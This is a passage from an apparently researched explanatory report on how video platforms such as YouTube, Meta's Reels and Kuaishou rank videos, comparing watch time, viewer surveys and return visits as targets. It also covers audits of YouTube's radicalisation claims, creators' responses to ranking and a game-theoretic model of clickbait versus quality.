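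De Toni and colleagues also looked at videos that someone saw twice. When people flagged a video on the second showing, they had played it for an average of 10.7 seconds that time, compared with 10.5 seconds for videos they never flagged. They may have spent some of that time finding the button, which takes several taps, or checking that the video was as bad as it seemed. The researchers suggest treating very short plays as an early warning of unwanted content, but most of these warnings would be false, because one play in five had no watch time and hardly any of those led to a complaint.

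Flags are also rare. About 60 percent of these users flagged fewer than one video in a thousand, and roughly 70 percent of the original sample never flagged anything. The comparison covers only strong dislike, so it doesn't show whether watch time separates good videos from merely dull ones.

### Similar videos and longer sessions

In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an open-source video site they built, where researchers outside the big companies can run their own experiments. In their first study, 30 university students each used the site for at least 20 minutes a day over four days, choosing from 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. For two days, the suggestions beside each video came from that video's category. For the other two, they came equally from all five. Half the students started with the same-category suggestions and half with the mixed ones.

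| Median across students | Similar | Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds on each video's page | 44.8 | 34.0 |
| Watch time per session, seconds | 1,078.5 | 700.2 |
| Videos per session | 25 | 23 |

Similar suggestions raised watch time per session by 54 percent, and all three differences were statistically significant. A platform that ranked by session watch time would adopt the similar suggestions.

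The study did not report whether the students liked their sessions more, although the software can run surveys. In the two-selves model, Kim and Lee's results could mean that similar suggestions raised q, by giving students more of what interested them, or p, by making it harder to stop. The study also set a daily minimum. A student who had to watch for 20 minutes could do so in one long session or two short ones, so longer sessions don't necessarily mean that anyone watched more in total. When students left a video's page, they left the site about equally often under either policy (2.5 percent of the time with similar suggestions and 3.0 percent with diverse ones). With diverse suggestions, they returned to the home feed more often, perhaps to look for something else they liked.

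### Short video, sleep and mood

Few experiments have changed how a short-video app works and measured the effect on wellbeing. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes one on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers gave some participants an incentive to turn off personalised recommendations for four weeks and others an incentive to stop using the app. People without personalisation used Douyin less even after the four weeks, and they reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who stopped using it went back to their old habits afterwards, and their mental health was worse than the control group's. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so these findings are preliminary. If they hold up, they suggest that personalised ranking adds to the habit, but also that people get something from the app that they miss without it.

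*Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* follows people who took up TikTok. Heavy users' total screen time rose by 221 minutes a week, or about half an hour a day, even though they spent less time on games and other social media. The rise was largest late at night, and they went to bed later and slept somewhat less. Light users showed no change. Some of the difference between the groups is to be expected, because people were sorted by how much they used TikTok after joining, but the sleep results at least point to a harm that would look like success in a platform's viewing data.

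Most other research on short video is correlational. A review in *Psychological Bulletin* in September 2025 combined 71 studies with nearly 100,000 participants and linked short video to poorer attention and mental health. According to PsyPost, the links were stronger in studies that used addiction scales than in those that measured time. If so, hours watched are a poor guide to harm, although the scales include questions about loss of control and distress, which inevitably overlap with poor mental health. According to a second article in Reason (2025), the finding on attention and other cognitive traits came from only 14 of the studies, all conducted in China. *Binge-watching on TikTok vs Netflix*, a 2026 survey of 415 people, found lower wellbeing among those who binged on short videos than among those who binged on long ones, but this may be because unhappy people prefer short videos.

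*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* shows how much a study's design can affect its results. Of 373 young adults, 295 chose to give up social media for a week, and their depression symptoms fell by 24.8 percent and their anxiety symptoms by 16.1 percent. The drop in anxiety was 0.44 standard deviations, several times the improvements in the large deactivation experiments. But the participants who took the break had volunteered for it and probably expected it to help, and the study had no randomly assigned control group that kept using social media.

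### The radicalisation claim

Chaslot's charge that watch time rewarded conspiracy theories was part of a wider accusation that YouTube steered viewers toward extreme videos. In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that after she watched Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube's autoplay showed her white-supremacist videos, and that videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism. She suspected that the algorithm recommended increasingly extreme videos because they kept people watching longer. In June 2019 Kevin Roose profiled Caleb Cain in the same paper, using Cain's history of more than 12,000 videos to trace his drift into the far right and, later, out of it.

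Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, disputed the mechanism in March 2019, telling Roose that extreme videos do not produce more watch time than others. But YouTube had announced that January that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In December it reported that the time Americans spent on such videos after recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70 percent on average. The recommender had evidently been sending some people to these videos, though the percentage does not show how many.

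Researchers cannot tell from one person's history what the recommender adds and what the viewer was already looking for. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two by recording the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels, and they often arrived through subscriptions or links on other websites. Milli and colleagues cite this study among several that point to deliberate choice as an alternative explanation.

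Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts instead of human viewers. They trained the accounts on videos of a particular political leaning and then had them follow YouTube's recommendations. The share of recommendations from extremist, conspiratorial and similar channels grew as the accounts kept following them, most of all for accounts trained on far-right videos, but it stayed below 2.5 percent.

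Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used "counterfactual bots". Several bots first watch the same videos, in the same order, as a real person. One then keeps watching what that person watched, while the others pick from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Any difference between them comes from the person's own choices. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations saw less partisan material than the real viewers did. The gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos, so the recommender was, if anything, moderating what those viewers watched.

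Together, these audits make it unlikely that YouTube's recommender was leading large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremism after 2019. They can't rule this out for the system that Tufekci and Chaslot described, because YouTube had changed it by then. They also test the recommender as a whole, and none compares ranking by watch time with ranking by something else. The algorithm's influence is also harder to separate from viewers' choices than the audits' designs imply, because, as Milli and colleagues note, people tend to follow accounts the ranking has already shown them. A YouTube subscription from 2020 may have begun as a recommendation in 2017.

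Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) had nearly 9,000 people use a video site that resembled YouTube and gave some of them politically slanted recommendations. The recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions, at least in the short run.

### The case for trusting viewers' choices

Entertainment can be worth having without improving anyone, and people can overuse a service they are glad to have. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single platform is worth from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

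The loss is $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents for each hour of overuse at 48 unwanted minutes a day. In the model, most of the extra time is worth nearly as much to people as whatever they would have done instead. But estimates of a platform's worth come mainly from asking people how much payment they would need to stop using it, and Bursztyn's students asked for money to give up an app that most of them would have paid to abolish.

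The wellbeing effects are also small, between 0.04 and 0.09 standard deviations in the large randomised experiments. Averages like these are compatible with no harm to most people and a serious problem for a minority, such as the 13 percent who lost more than 100 minutes a day. The experiments also lasted only weeks, so they can't show what ten years of late nights would do, or whether people eventually find a better use for the time.

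What people say they want is also an imperfect guide to what is good for them. Someone who says in a survey that they would like more documentaries may be describing the person they hope to be, and an hour of comedy might do them more good after a hard day. This problem can't arise in the two-selves model, which treats the reflective self as always right.

Milli and colleagues found a different drawback when they re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but almost entirely because users had rejected tweets from their political opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile ones removed much of the hostility without narrowing the range of political views. The researchers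 based that rule on their own view of what is good for public debate, not on users' clicks or survey answers.

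## From 2019: surveys and return visits as additions to watch time

A platform can ask people whether they were glad they watched something. A YouTube spokeswoman said in 2019 that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that the company had since adopted two more internal measures. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The company intended the other, "quality watch time", to identify viewing that did people some good. Both measures affected recommendations, search results, advertising and creators' pay, although YouTube had not yet decided how to define quality.

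Viewers' own feedback is an awkward basis for a definition, because loyal fans tend to respond very favourably. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 likes for every dislike. Viewers can also use dislikes to protest. In December 2018, huge numbers disliked YouTube's own review of the year because they objected to its policies. Personalised ranking limits the damage, because a fan's enthusiasm mainly affects what that fan and similar viewers see. But it doesn't identify satisfied viewers who have been misinformed. YouTube has written that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that the company still does not want to recommend such videos.

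### Several predictions in one score

By 2019 YouTube's ranking combined watch time with other predictions. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe the system that chose the suggestions beside a playing video, and Southbridge Research's *Trying to understand this paper* reproduces their full text. For each of a few hundred candidates, a model predicted engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. The system then multiplied the predictions together, using weights that engineers tuned by hand to get good results on both. The usual form of such a product is

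*score = (prediction 1)^w₁ × (prediction 2)^w₂ × …*

A platform can also add the predictions, as in the example that Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, give of a typical formula:

*score = w₁ × prediction 1 + w₂ × prediction 2 + …*

In either case a larger weight gives a prediction more influence, and a weight of zero removes it.

The 2019 paper mainly proposed a network in which each prediction draws on its own mix of shared sub-networks, so that learning to predict clicks interferes less with learning to predict ratings. In a live test, the largest version raised the time people spent watching recommended videos by 0.45 percent and a survey-based satisfaction measure by 3.07 percent. Enlarging the old network to use the same amount of computation raised the two measures by 0.1 and 1.89 percent, so much of the satisfaction gain came from size alone. Both networks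 predicted satisfaction, so the test doesn't show what YouTube gained by adding satisfaction to watch time.

### Valued watch time

Goodrow described the surveys more fully in *On YouTube’s recommendation system* (2021). He admitted to sometimes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts their time as "valued watch time" only if they give it four or five. It also asks why they chose a high or low rating. A model trained on the answers predicts how other viewers would have responded, and engineers hold back some answers to test its predictions. The weight given to other signals varies from person to person. If someone shares every video they watch, even those they rate at one star, their shares get little weight.

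Suppose YouTube is choosing between two videos for one viewer (the numbers are invented):

| | Longer watch | Shorter watch |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted watch time, seconds | **240** | 150 |
| Predicted chance of four or five stars | 25% | **60%** |
| Expected valued watch time, seconds | 60 | **90** |

The last row multiplies the first two, which is right if the rating doesn't depend on how long the viewer stays. Ranking by valued watch time instead of watch time moves the second video ahead of the first. This corresponds to setting both weights in the product formula to 1. With a survey weight of 0.5, the scores would be 120 and 116, and the first video would stay ahead. The order flips at a weight of about 0.54. If the platform adds the two terms instead, with one point for each second of watch time, the order flips once a high rating predicted with certainty is worth more than about 257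 points. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys even if it gives them too little weight to change the order of its recommendations.

Valued watch time is also measured in minutes, so it would still rank the ten-minute ramble from the earlier example above the clip about the dripping tap, even though far more of the clip's viewers found it worth watching.

### From a few answers to a prediction for every video

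Survey answers are scarce. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5 percent of views and gets a response to fewer than 2 percent of those questionnaires, or less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

The platform first has to choose which views to ask about. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched at least seven seconds or half the video, so it gets no answers from those who swiped away at once. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta, placed surveys at random in a video feed, whether or not the person had skipped the video, which gives a fairer picture of failed recommendations.

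The people who respond are not a random sample either. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy viewers, of whom 80 percent liked a video, and 1,000 light viewers, of whom 40 percent did. If one heavy viewer in ten answers and one light viewer in fifty, it receives 100 answers from the first group and 20 from the second. Of these 120 answers, 88 are favourable, which suggests that 73 percent liked the video. The true figure is 60 percent. To correct for this, the platform divides each answer by the probability of getting it, so that a heavy viewer's answer counts 10 times and a light viewer's counts 50 times:

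*(80 × 10 + 8 × 50) ÷ (100 × 10 + 20 × 50) = 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 60%*

Meta's researchers estimated these probabilities from people's age, region, activity and time on the platform. The correction works only if the people who answer resemble the people in the same group who don't. If light viewers who disliked the video are especially likely to ignore the question, the result will still be too favourable.

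*USM* (2024) describes a system in which one model predicts how people will answer a survey and a second predicts who will submit it. The system uses the second model's output to correct the first. In the quarter of cases least likely to produce an answer, the original model scored a satisfied response above a dissatisfied one 71 percent of the time, and the corrected model did so 85.5 percent of the time. In A/B tests, the system reduced the rate of survey reports of sexual content by 1.44 percent and of inappropriate content by 3.53 percent.

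Next, a model learns to predict the survey answer for views that had no survey. Meta does this for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, by adding a small layer to its main ranking model. The main model already predicts likes, watch time and other behaviour from an enormous amount of data, so the new layer only learns how those predictions relate to survey answers. It might learn that a long expected watch with few expected likes usually means a poor rating. Thousands of answers a day are much more useful for this than for training a whole recommender. But two videos with the same inputs get the same predicted answer, even if viewers would feel very differently about them.

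Finally, the platform gives the predicted answer a weight in its ranking formula. On Reels, Meta gives videos with high predicted interest what it calls a modest boost and ranks those with low predicted interest lower.

### Interest on Facebook Reels

Meta published its account of the Reels model in January 2026. The survey asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5, which the model reduces to a match or no match. Meta compared its predictions with those of its earlier rules for inferring interest:

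| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | **63.2%** |
| Recall | 45.4% | **66.1%** |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | **71.5%** |

Precision is the share of the videos a method labels as matches that viewers also considered matches. Recall is the share of the real matches that it finds, and accuracy is the share of all videos that it labels correctly. Together, the three figures imply that viewers considered about 39 percent of the videos a match. Choosing videos at random would therefore have given a precision of 39 percent, only nine points below the earlier rules. Labelling every video a mismatch would have been right about 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than those rules. The survey model is a large improvement, but the earlier rules were very poor, and more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are mismatches.

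In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure, and it doesn't say whether watch time rose or fell.

A viewer's interest in a video also doesn't show that watching it is good for them. A person can say that a celebrity gossip clip matches their interests a great deal and still regret staying up to watch it.

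### Asking whether people will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues wanted a survey question that would predict return visits. After a recommended video, they asked some people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They asked others either the Reels question about interests or "Was this video worth your time?" From December 2024 to January 2025, they collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question in 18 countries.

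They then predicted whether each person would come back the next day and watch more than a few videos. A model that used people's recent activity, along with facts about them and the video, was right 78 percent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 percent. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73 to 76 percent. The answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

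This result is not very surprising, because viewers who say whether they will return are forecasting the same outcome as the model. Even someone who opens the app every night against their better judgement can truthfully answer "very likely". Of the three questions, the one about whether the video was worth the time comes closest to measuring viewer welfare, but it did not improve the forecast. A platform that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits will tend to discard questions like that one.

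To use the answers in ranking, the researchers trained a model to estimate p, the probability that a person would give one of the two favourable answers. They adjusted the existing score only when the model was fairly sure:

*if p > 0.76: new score = old score + α*

*if p < 0.38: new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)*

Engineers choose α and β, and videos between the two thresholds keep their old score. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 percent, with a margin of error of 0.026. Complaints changed much more, with "not interested" presses falling by 2.6 percent and reported content by 1.36 percent. The evidence that people saw fewer unwanted videos is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they came back more often.

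The 2025 version of the paper presented the question as a way to capture users' long-term interests. But in the version published in 2026, Bakhshi and colleagues say that next-day returns and a two-week experiment do not establish longer-run value.

### Kuaishou's questionnaire

Kuaishou asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Unlike Meta's engineers, Kuaishou's wanted the answers to change the main ranking model directly while it was learning from live data. But there were more than 10,000 views for every answer, so the answers would have little effect on the model under ordinary training.

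Their system, EASQ, gives the questionnaire its own small set of adjustable weights inside the larger model. The main model can use what these weights have learned, but its behavioural data cannot overwrite them. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

*total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × questionnaire loss + λ₂ × alignment loss*

The behaviour loss trains the main model on watching, liking and other actions. The questionnaire loss trains the separate branch to score satisfying videos above disappointing ones. The alignment loss pushes the main model towards the same order, using a method that AI developers devised to fit language models to human preferences. Only the main model's score decides what people see, so λ₂ largely controls how strongly questionnaire answers can change the ranking it learns from behaviour.

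In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers increased, dissatisfied answers decreased, and watch time, likes, shares and retention rose. Li and colleagues also checked the questionnaire's validity by comparing the answers with behaviour. Satisfied viewers had engaged with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied viewers had engaged less. This is odd support for the questionnaire, because Kuaishou introduced it on the grounds that behaviour is an unreliable guide to satisfaction, so the answers are most useful when they disagree with behaviour.

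Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, built Kuaishou's next version around disagreements of a related kind, between one behavioural prediction and another. A video might have a long expected watch time but few expected likes. Their model, UAME, gives each video a satisfaction score μ and an uncertainty σ², and estimates the probability that video i should rank above video j as

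*P(i above j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) ÷ √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are 2 and 1 and both uncertainties are 0.5, the probability is 84 percent. If both uncertainties are 2, it is 69 percent. Training then gives extra weight to the uncertain pairs, on the theory that behaviour is most likely to mislead there. The questionnaire data support this theory. Across 3 million samples, uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the order that behaviour implied and the order that the answers implied.

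Adding UAME to EASQ also brought the ranking closer to the questionnaire answers in offline tests. In the live test, however, Shao and colleagues reported only behaviour and retention, which they describe as satisfaction metrics. That description assumes that what viewers do shows how satisfied they are, which is the assumption the questionnaire was supposed to replace.

All of these surveys ask about one video at a time, so their answers would not show that a viewer was satisfied with each of sixty clips but unhappy about having spent an hour on them.

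### Return visits as a target

Retention has some advantages over watch time. A single very long session doesn't increase it much, and people who regret the time they spent watching may stop coming back.

Return visits are a poor label for a single recommendation, though. The platform has to wait a day or a week to find out whether someone returned, and by then the person may have seen hundreds of videos. Suppose 80 percent of viewers come back the next day, and one bad video lowers this to 79.9 percent. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take an experiment with about 2.6 million viewers in each group, for one video. Companies can measure the effect of a whole new ranking system this way, but they need something faster to rank individual videos, which is why Meta looked for a survey answer that predicts returns.

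YouTube's Learned Ranking Function, which it launched first for the suggestions beside a video and later for the home page and Shorts, deals with part of the delay. It credits a recommendation with the satisfaction the viewer gets from later watching anywhere on YouTube, with less credit for what comes later. It also subtracts what would have happened anyway:

*score = [chance of click ÷ (chance of click + chance of leaving)] × (value after click − value after leaving)*

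"Leaving" means leaving the list of suggestions without clicking, perhaps to open the home page and watch something else. Suppose a viewer who leaves would get 20 points of satisfaction elsewhere on YouTube. A click on video X leads to 26 points, and the bracket for X equals 0.5. A click on video Y leads to 32 points, and the bracket for Y equals 0.3. Without subtracting the 20 points, X scores 13 and Y scores 9.6. After the subtraction, X scores 3 and Y scores 3.6, so Y ranks first.

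Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the system ignores the value of what viewers do after leaving. Satisfaction from watch-page suggestions rose by 0.2 percent, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent. A team that measured only the watch page would have kept the worse version. Wu and colleagues call their goal long-term satisfaction, but they train the system on the past few days of viewing, so it would miss an effect that took months to develop.

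Retention would share a weakness with watch time even if platforms could wait indefinitely to measure it, because habit raises both. In the digital addiction experiment, people paid to cut their phone use were still using their phones less several weeks after the payments stopped. A change that strengthens the habit, or makes people afraid of missing what their friends have seen, will bring more people back the next day even if the videos are no better. Measuring sessions per user, as Meta did, adds another ambiguity, because someone who checks the app ten times a day instead of five appears twice as loyal. If a better recommender lets people find what they want sooner and open the app less often, these measures fall despite the improvement.

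### YouTube's systems in 2026

YouTube's ranking still combines many signals, according to the latest descriptions, from September 2026. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) covers the suggestions beside a playing video. Engineers added predictions of whether a viewer will continue, like, dislike or subscribe, which are used only in training to help the model learn its other predictions. YouTube judges such changes by their effect on the whole service, since a gain in these suggestions may cause a loss on the home page or in Shorts.

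For Shorts, Chang and colleagues treat watch time as one noisy measurement among several, along with likes, shares, negative feedback and survey-style answers. One part of their model accounts for what video length, the session and the viewer's general habits can predict. The rest estimates what is specific to this viewer and this video. The ranking score uses the consumption and reaction scores but leaves out a third score for how readily the person presses buttons of any kind. Watch time still counts toward the ranking, but a dislike no longer helps a video the way it apparently did in the days of the reply girls.

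In a 14-day A/B test, the model raised YouTube's main measure of "viewer enjoyment" by 2.67 percent. Guardrail metrics, which a company monitors to check that a change does no harm elsewhere, were neutral. Chang and colleagues don't define enjoyment or list the guardrails, so outsiders can't tell how much the measure depends on surveys or whether watch time was one of the guardrails.

### When satisfaction and watch time conflict

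Surveys matter most when they disagree with watch time. If better answers always came with more viewing, a company could ignore the surveys and reach much the same place. A harder test is whether any platform has kept a change that improved survey answers even though watch time fell. These are the main published results:

| Change | Survey or satisfaction measure | Watch time | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
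| YouTube's 2019 network | +3.07% | +0.45% | not reported |
| YouTube's Learned Ranking Function, first two launches | +0.21%, then +0.66% | not reported | not reported |
| Meta's Reels survey model | high ratings +5.4% | not reported | up, no figure |
| Retentive Relevance | not reported | not reported | sessions +0.030% |
| EASQ, two parts of the app | satisfied answers +0.93%, +0.53% | +0.56%, +0.46% | +0.042%, +0.043% |
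| UAME, compared with EASQ | not reported | +0.22% | +0.015% |
| YouTube Shorts, 2026 | "viewer enjoyment" +2.67% | not reported | not reported |

None of the seven papers reports better survey answers along with less viewing, and four leave out watch time altogether. One explanation is that people watch more when recommendations suit them. Another is that companies mostly publish changes they launched, and they are reluctant to launch anything that reduces engagement. If half of all changes that pleased viewers also cut watch time, and companies rejected that half, the published record would look the same.

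The Learned Ranking Function makes such limits explicit. It maximises satisfaction while keeping several secondary objectives above set floors. Wu and colleagues don't name those objectives. If watch time is one of them, the system can't let it fall below its floor, no matter how much viewers would prefer the alternative.

Two known decisions come close to passing the test. YouTube kept its demotion of tabloid-style videos despite a small early dip in watch time, but watch time later recovered, and YouTube's accounts of the episode include no survey results. Facebook accepted a much larger loss. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that changes including showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day. He presented this as good for users' wellbeing but did not publish survey answers from before and after the changes.

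Experiments this short are unlikely to produce further examples. Kuaishou tested its questionnaire systems for one week, and Meta's Retentive Relevance tests and YouTube's Shorts tests ran for two. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to respond fully to a change in advertising. If viewers are as slow to notice better recommendations, a change that reduces watch time at first but brings people back later will look like a failure when the company decides whether to keep it.

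## From 2022: what creators make when they compete for engagement

The experiments on surveys and return visits compared different rankings of the same videos. Over months, a ranking also affects which videos creators make. Since 2022, several research groups have built mathematical models of how creators respond to rankings, and others have asked creators how they work.

### Openings, graphs and posting schedules

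Rene Ritchie, whose job at YouTube is to explain the company to creators, tells them to hook viewers at once and use more cliffhangers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Hook Viewers Immediately*. YouTube also gives creators a graph of how much of the audience is watching at each moment of a video. Google explains in its guide that a gradual decline means viewers are losing interest. A spike may mean that they loved a passage, or that it was so unclear they had to replay it. A creator who edits from the graph has much the same problem as the recommender, because both can see only what people watched.

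A style that holds viewers early in a video may do worse later. *An analytical and experimental study of the energy transition discourse on YouTube* (2025) compared a conversational channel with an academic one. In full-length videos, the conversational channel held viewers better from 2 to 7 percent of the way through, but the academic channel did better from 23 to 70 percent. Because the study compared only two channels, differences between their presenters or audiences could explain the result as easily as style.

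For *Proxona* (2024), researchers interviewed 13 creators, who relied mainly on YouTube's statistics and on comments. These showed what viewers did but not why. One man wanted to reach more women and people in their thirties but did not know what to make for them. Creators in *Architectures, algorithms and agency*, 13 interviewed and two responding in writing, also used statistics and comments to understand their audience.

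Some creators change a story while it is still running. For *Audience in the Loop*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people, mostly writers, who work on Chinese micro-dramas, which are serials with episodes of one to three minutes. The writers adjusted plots and characters in response to comments, reposts and memes. They learned more about the audience's feelings from reposts and tags than from likes. They often acted, directed and edited as well. Micro-drama writers often fall back on stock types because viewers have to recognise a character within seconds.

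Extra work on a video doesn't reliably make it perform better. *Investigating the dissemination of STEM content on social media with computational tools* (2024) found no relationship between how long 125 short science videos took to make and how well they performed. Some that took more than a week did no better than others that took less than half an hour. The paper presents this as encouraging because busy scientists can reach a large audience, but it also means that a creator who spends a week on a video may gain nothing from the extra work.

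Many creators believe they have to post often. YouTube has said that it does not favour people who do (Michigan Public, 2018). But viewers may prefer channels that post more, and the ranking responds to viewers, so a creator deciding whether to take a holiday may face much the same pressure as if YouTube did favour frequent posting.

Because YouTube explains so little, creators also develop shared theories about it. *Decolonial Discourse in Postcolonial Contexts* (2026) describes YouTubers who worked out together why the company might have blocked their videos or cut their income. Some popular theories are probably wrong. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, disputed the belief that a video's first hour determines how well it does, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*.

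Creators do not always choose what they think the algorithm rewards. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, asked 584 creators how they would handle a hateful comment. The creators thought replying would help them most with the algorithm, but their emotional safety and public image, rather than this belief, predicted what they said they would do. One comment has little effect on a creator's income, so creators may follow the algorithm more closely when they choose a title.

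*Playing “Google’s Game”* (Eschebach, Banovic and McDonald, 2025) reports interviews with 12 popular educational YouTubers. They used clickbait but tried to keep it consistent with teaching, for example by tying a lesson to a current trend. They turned down sponsors who would make them look less credible, and kept important lessons free. Earning a living from several sources at once exhausted them.

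A survey of 542 North American creators, published in November 2025, suggests that such exhaustion is common. Feifer (2025), in *I Can't Afford to Take Breaks*, reports that 62 percent had experienced burnout and 69 percent had unstable finances because of their work. *Creator Mental Health Study Shows Rising Burnout & Financial Strain* gives the same figure for finances and says 66 percent were stressed about how their content performed, whereas Tubefilter gives 69 percent as the share who obsess over performance. *Content creators are struggling with mental health, study finds*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that one in ten had had suicidal thoughts related to their work, nearly double the rate in the American population. In Net Influencer's *Content creators twice as likely to experience suicidal thoughts as general population*, one creator complains that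 views fell by 80 percent without warning. The survey cannot separate the effect of ranking from the ordinary insecurity of freelance work, and creators may differ from the general population in age and other ways.

### A model of quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can raise engagement in two ways. Quality is expensive to produce, and viewers like it. Tricks, such as a sensational thumbnail, are cheaper, and viewers dislike them. The game has four steps:

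1. Each creator chooses the quality *q* and the amount of tricks *g* in one video.
2. A viewer arrives, with a tolerance for tricks *t*.
3. The platform sets aside any video that would leave this viewer worse off than watching nothing, and recommends the most engaging of the rest.
4. The viewer watches it. If no video is left, the viewer watches nothing.

In a simple version, the quantities are

*engagement = q + g*

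*viewer's benefit = 1 + q − g ÷ t*

*creator's payoff = chance of winning the recommendation − q − c × g*

The 1 in the second line is the value to the viewer of a video made with no effort. The number c, which lies between 0 and 1, is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. The model also covers watch time. If quality makes viewers want to continue and tricks make it hard for them to stop, the engagement formula becomes the session length in Kleinberg's two-selves model.

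Immorlica and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no creator can do better by changing only their own strategy. Creators have to randomise, because a rival could beat any predictable video by adding slightly more quality or tricks. The researchers prove that there is always an equilibrium in which all creators randomise in the same way.

Suppose there are two creators, tricks are free (c = 0) and every viewer has a tolerance of 1. A creator who makes a video of quality q will add tricks until the viewer is only just willing to watch, at g = 1 + q. A video with fewer tricks would lose to a rival's of the same quality, and the viewer would refuse one with more. Each extra unit of quality makes room for another unit of tricks, so the best videos in this model have the most clickbait. Real creators do something similar when they put a lurid thumbnail on a carefully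 made documentary.

In equilibrium, each creator's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A video with a quality of 0.6 beats the rival's 60 percent of the time and costs 0.6 to make, so the creator breaks even, as at every other level in the range. The table compares this outcome with what the same creators would do under two other rankings:

| Ranking | Average quality watched | Average engagement | Viewer's benefit |
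|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0.67 | **2.33** | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | **1.67** |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement gets the platform the most engagement, but creators add tricks until viewers get no benefit from watching. Viewers would be better off with random recommendations, under which creators put no effort into quality or tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks and get some value from a video made with no effort. Many such videos are worth nothing to viewers, who then get no benefit under either system. When viewers differ in tolerance, either system can be better for them.

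### Losing engagement by ranking for it

Now suppose that tricks are still free, but half the viewers are fussy and accept almost none (t is close to 0), while the other half are more tolerant (t = 0.5). A creator can no longer make one video that both suits everybody and wins on engagement.

In equilibrium, each creator makes a clean video half the time, with a quality anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The other half of the time, the creator makes a tricky one, with a quality from 0 to 0.25 and as many tricks as tolerant viewers will accept. A clean video of quality q wins the fussy viewers if the rival's video is tricky or is a worse clean one, which has a probability of 0.5 + q. It wins the tolerant viewers only against a worse clean video, with a probability of q. Averaging the two and subtracting the cost gives

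*(0.5 + q + q) ÷ 2 − q = 0.25*

A tricky video wins only tolerant viewers, with a probability of 0.5 + 2q, and its payoff is

*(0.5 + 2q) ÷ 2 − q = 0.25*

Both kinds of video give a creator the same payoff at every quality in their range, so neither creator has a reason to change. Ranking by quality would produce clean videos with a quality between 0 and 1, as before.

| Average engagement | Ranked by engagement | Ranked by quality |
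|---|---|---|
| Fussy viewers | 0.21 | **0.67** |
| Tolerant viewers | 0.61 | **0.67** |
| All viewers | 0.41 | **0.67** |

Ranking by engagement now produces less engagement, even among viewers who tolerate tricks. It splits the audience, and a creator who can realistically win only half the viewers puts less effort into quality. A quarter of the time, both creators make videos that use tricks, and viewers who don't tolerate tricks find nothing to watch.

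A platform would struggle to discover this by testing, because ranking a fixed set of videos by engagement produces the most engagement by definition. That ranking would do best in every test completed before creators had time to respond.

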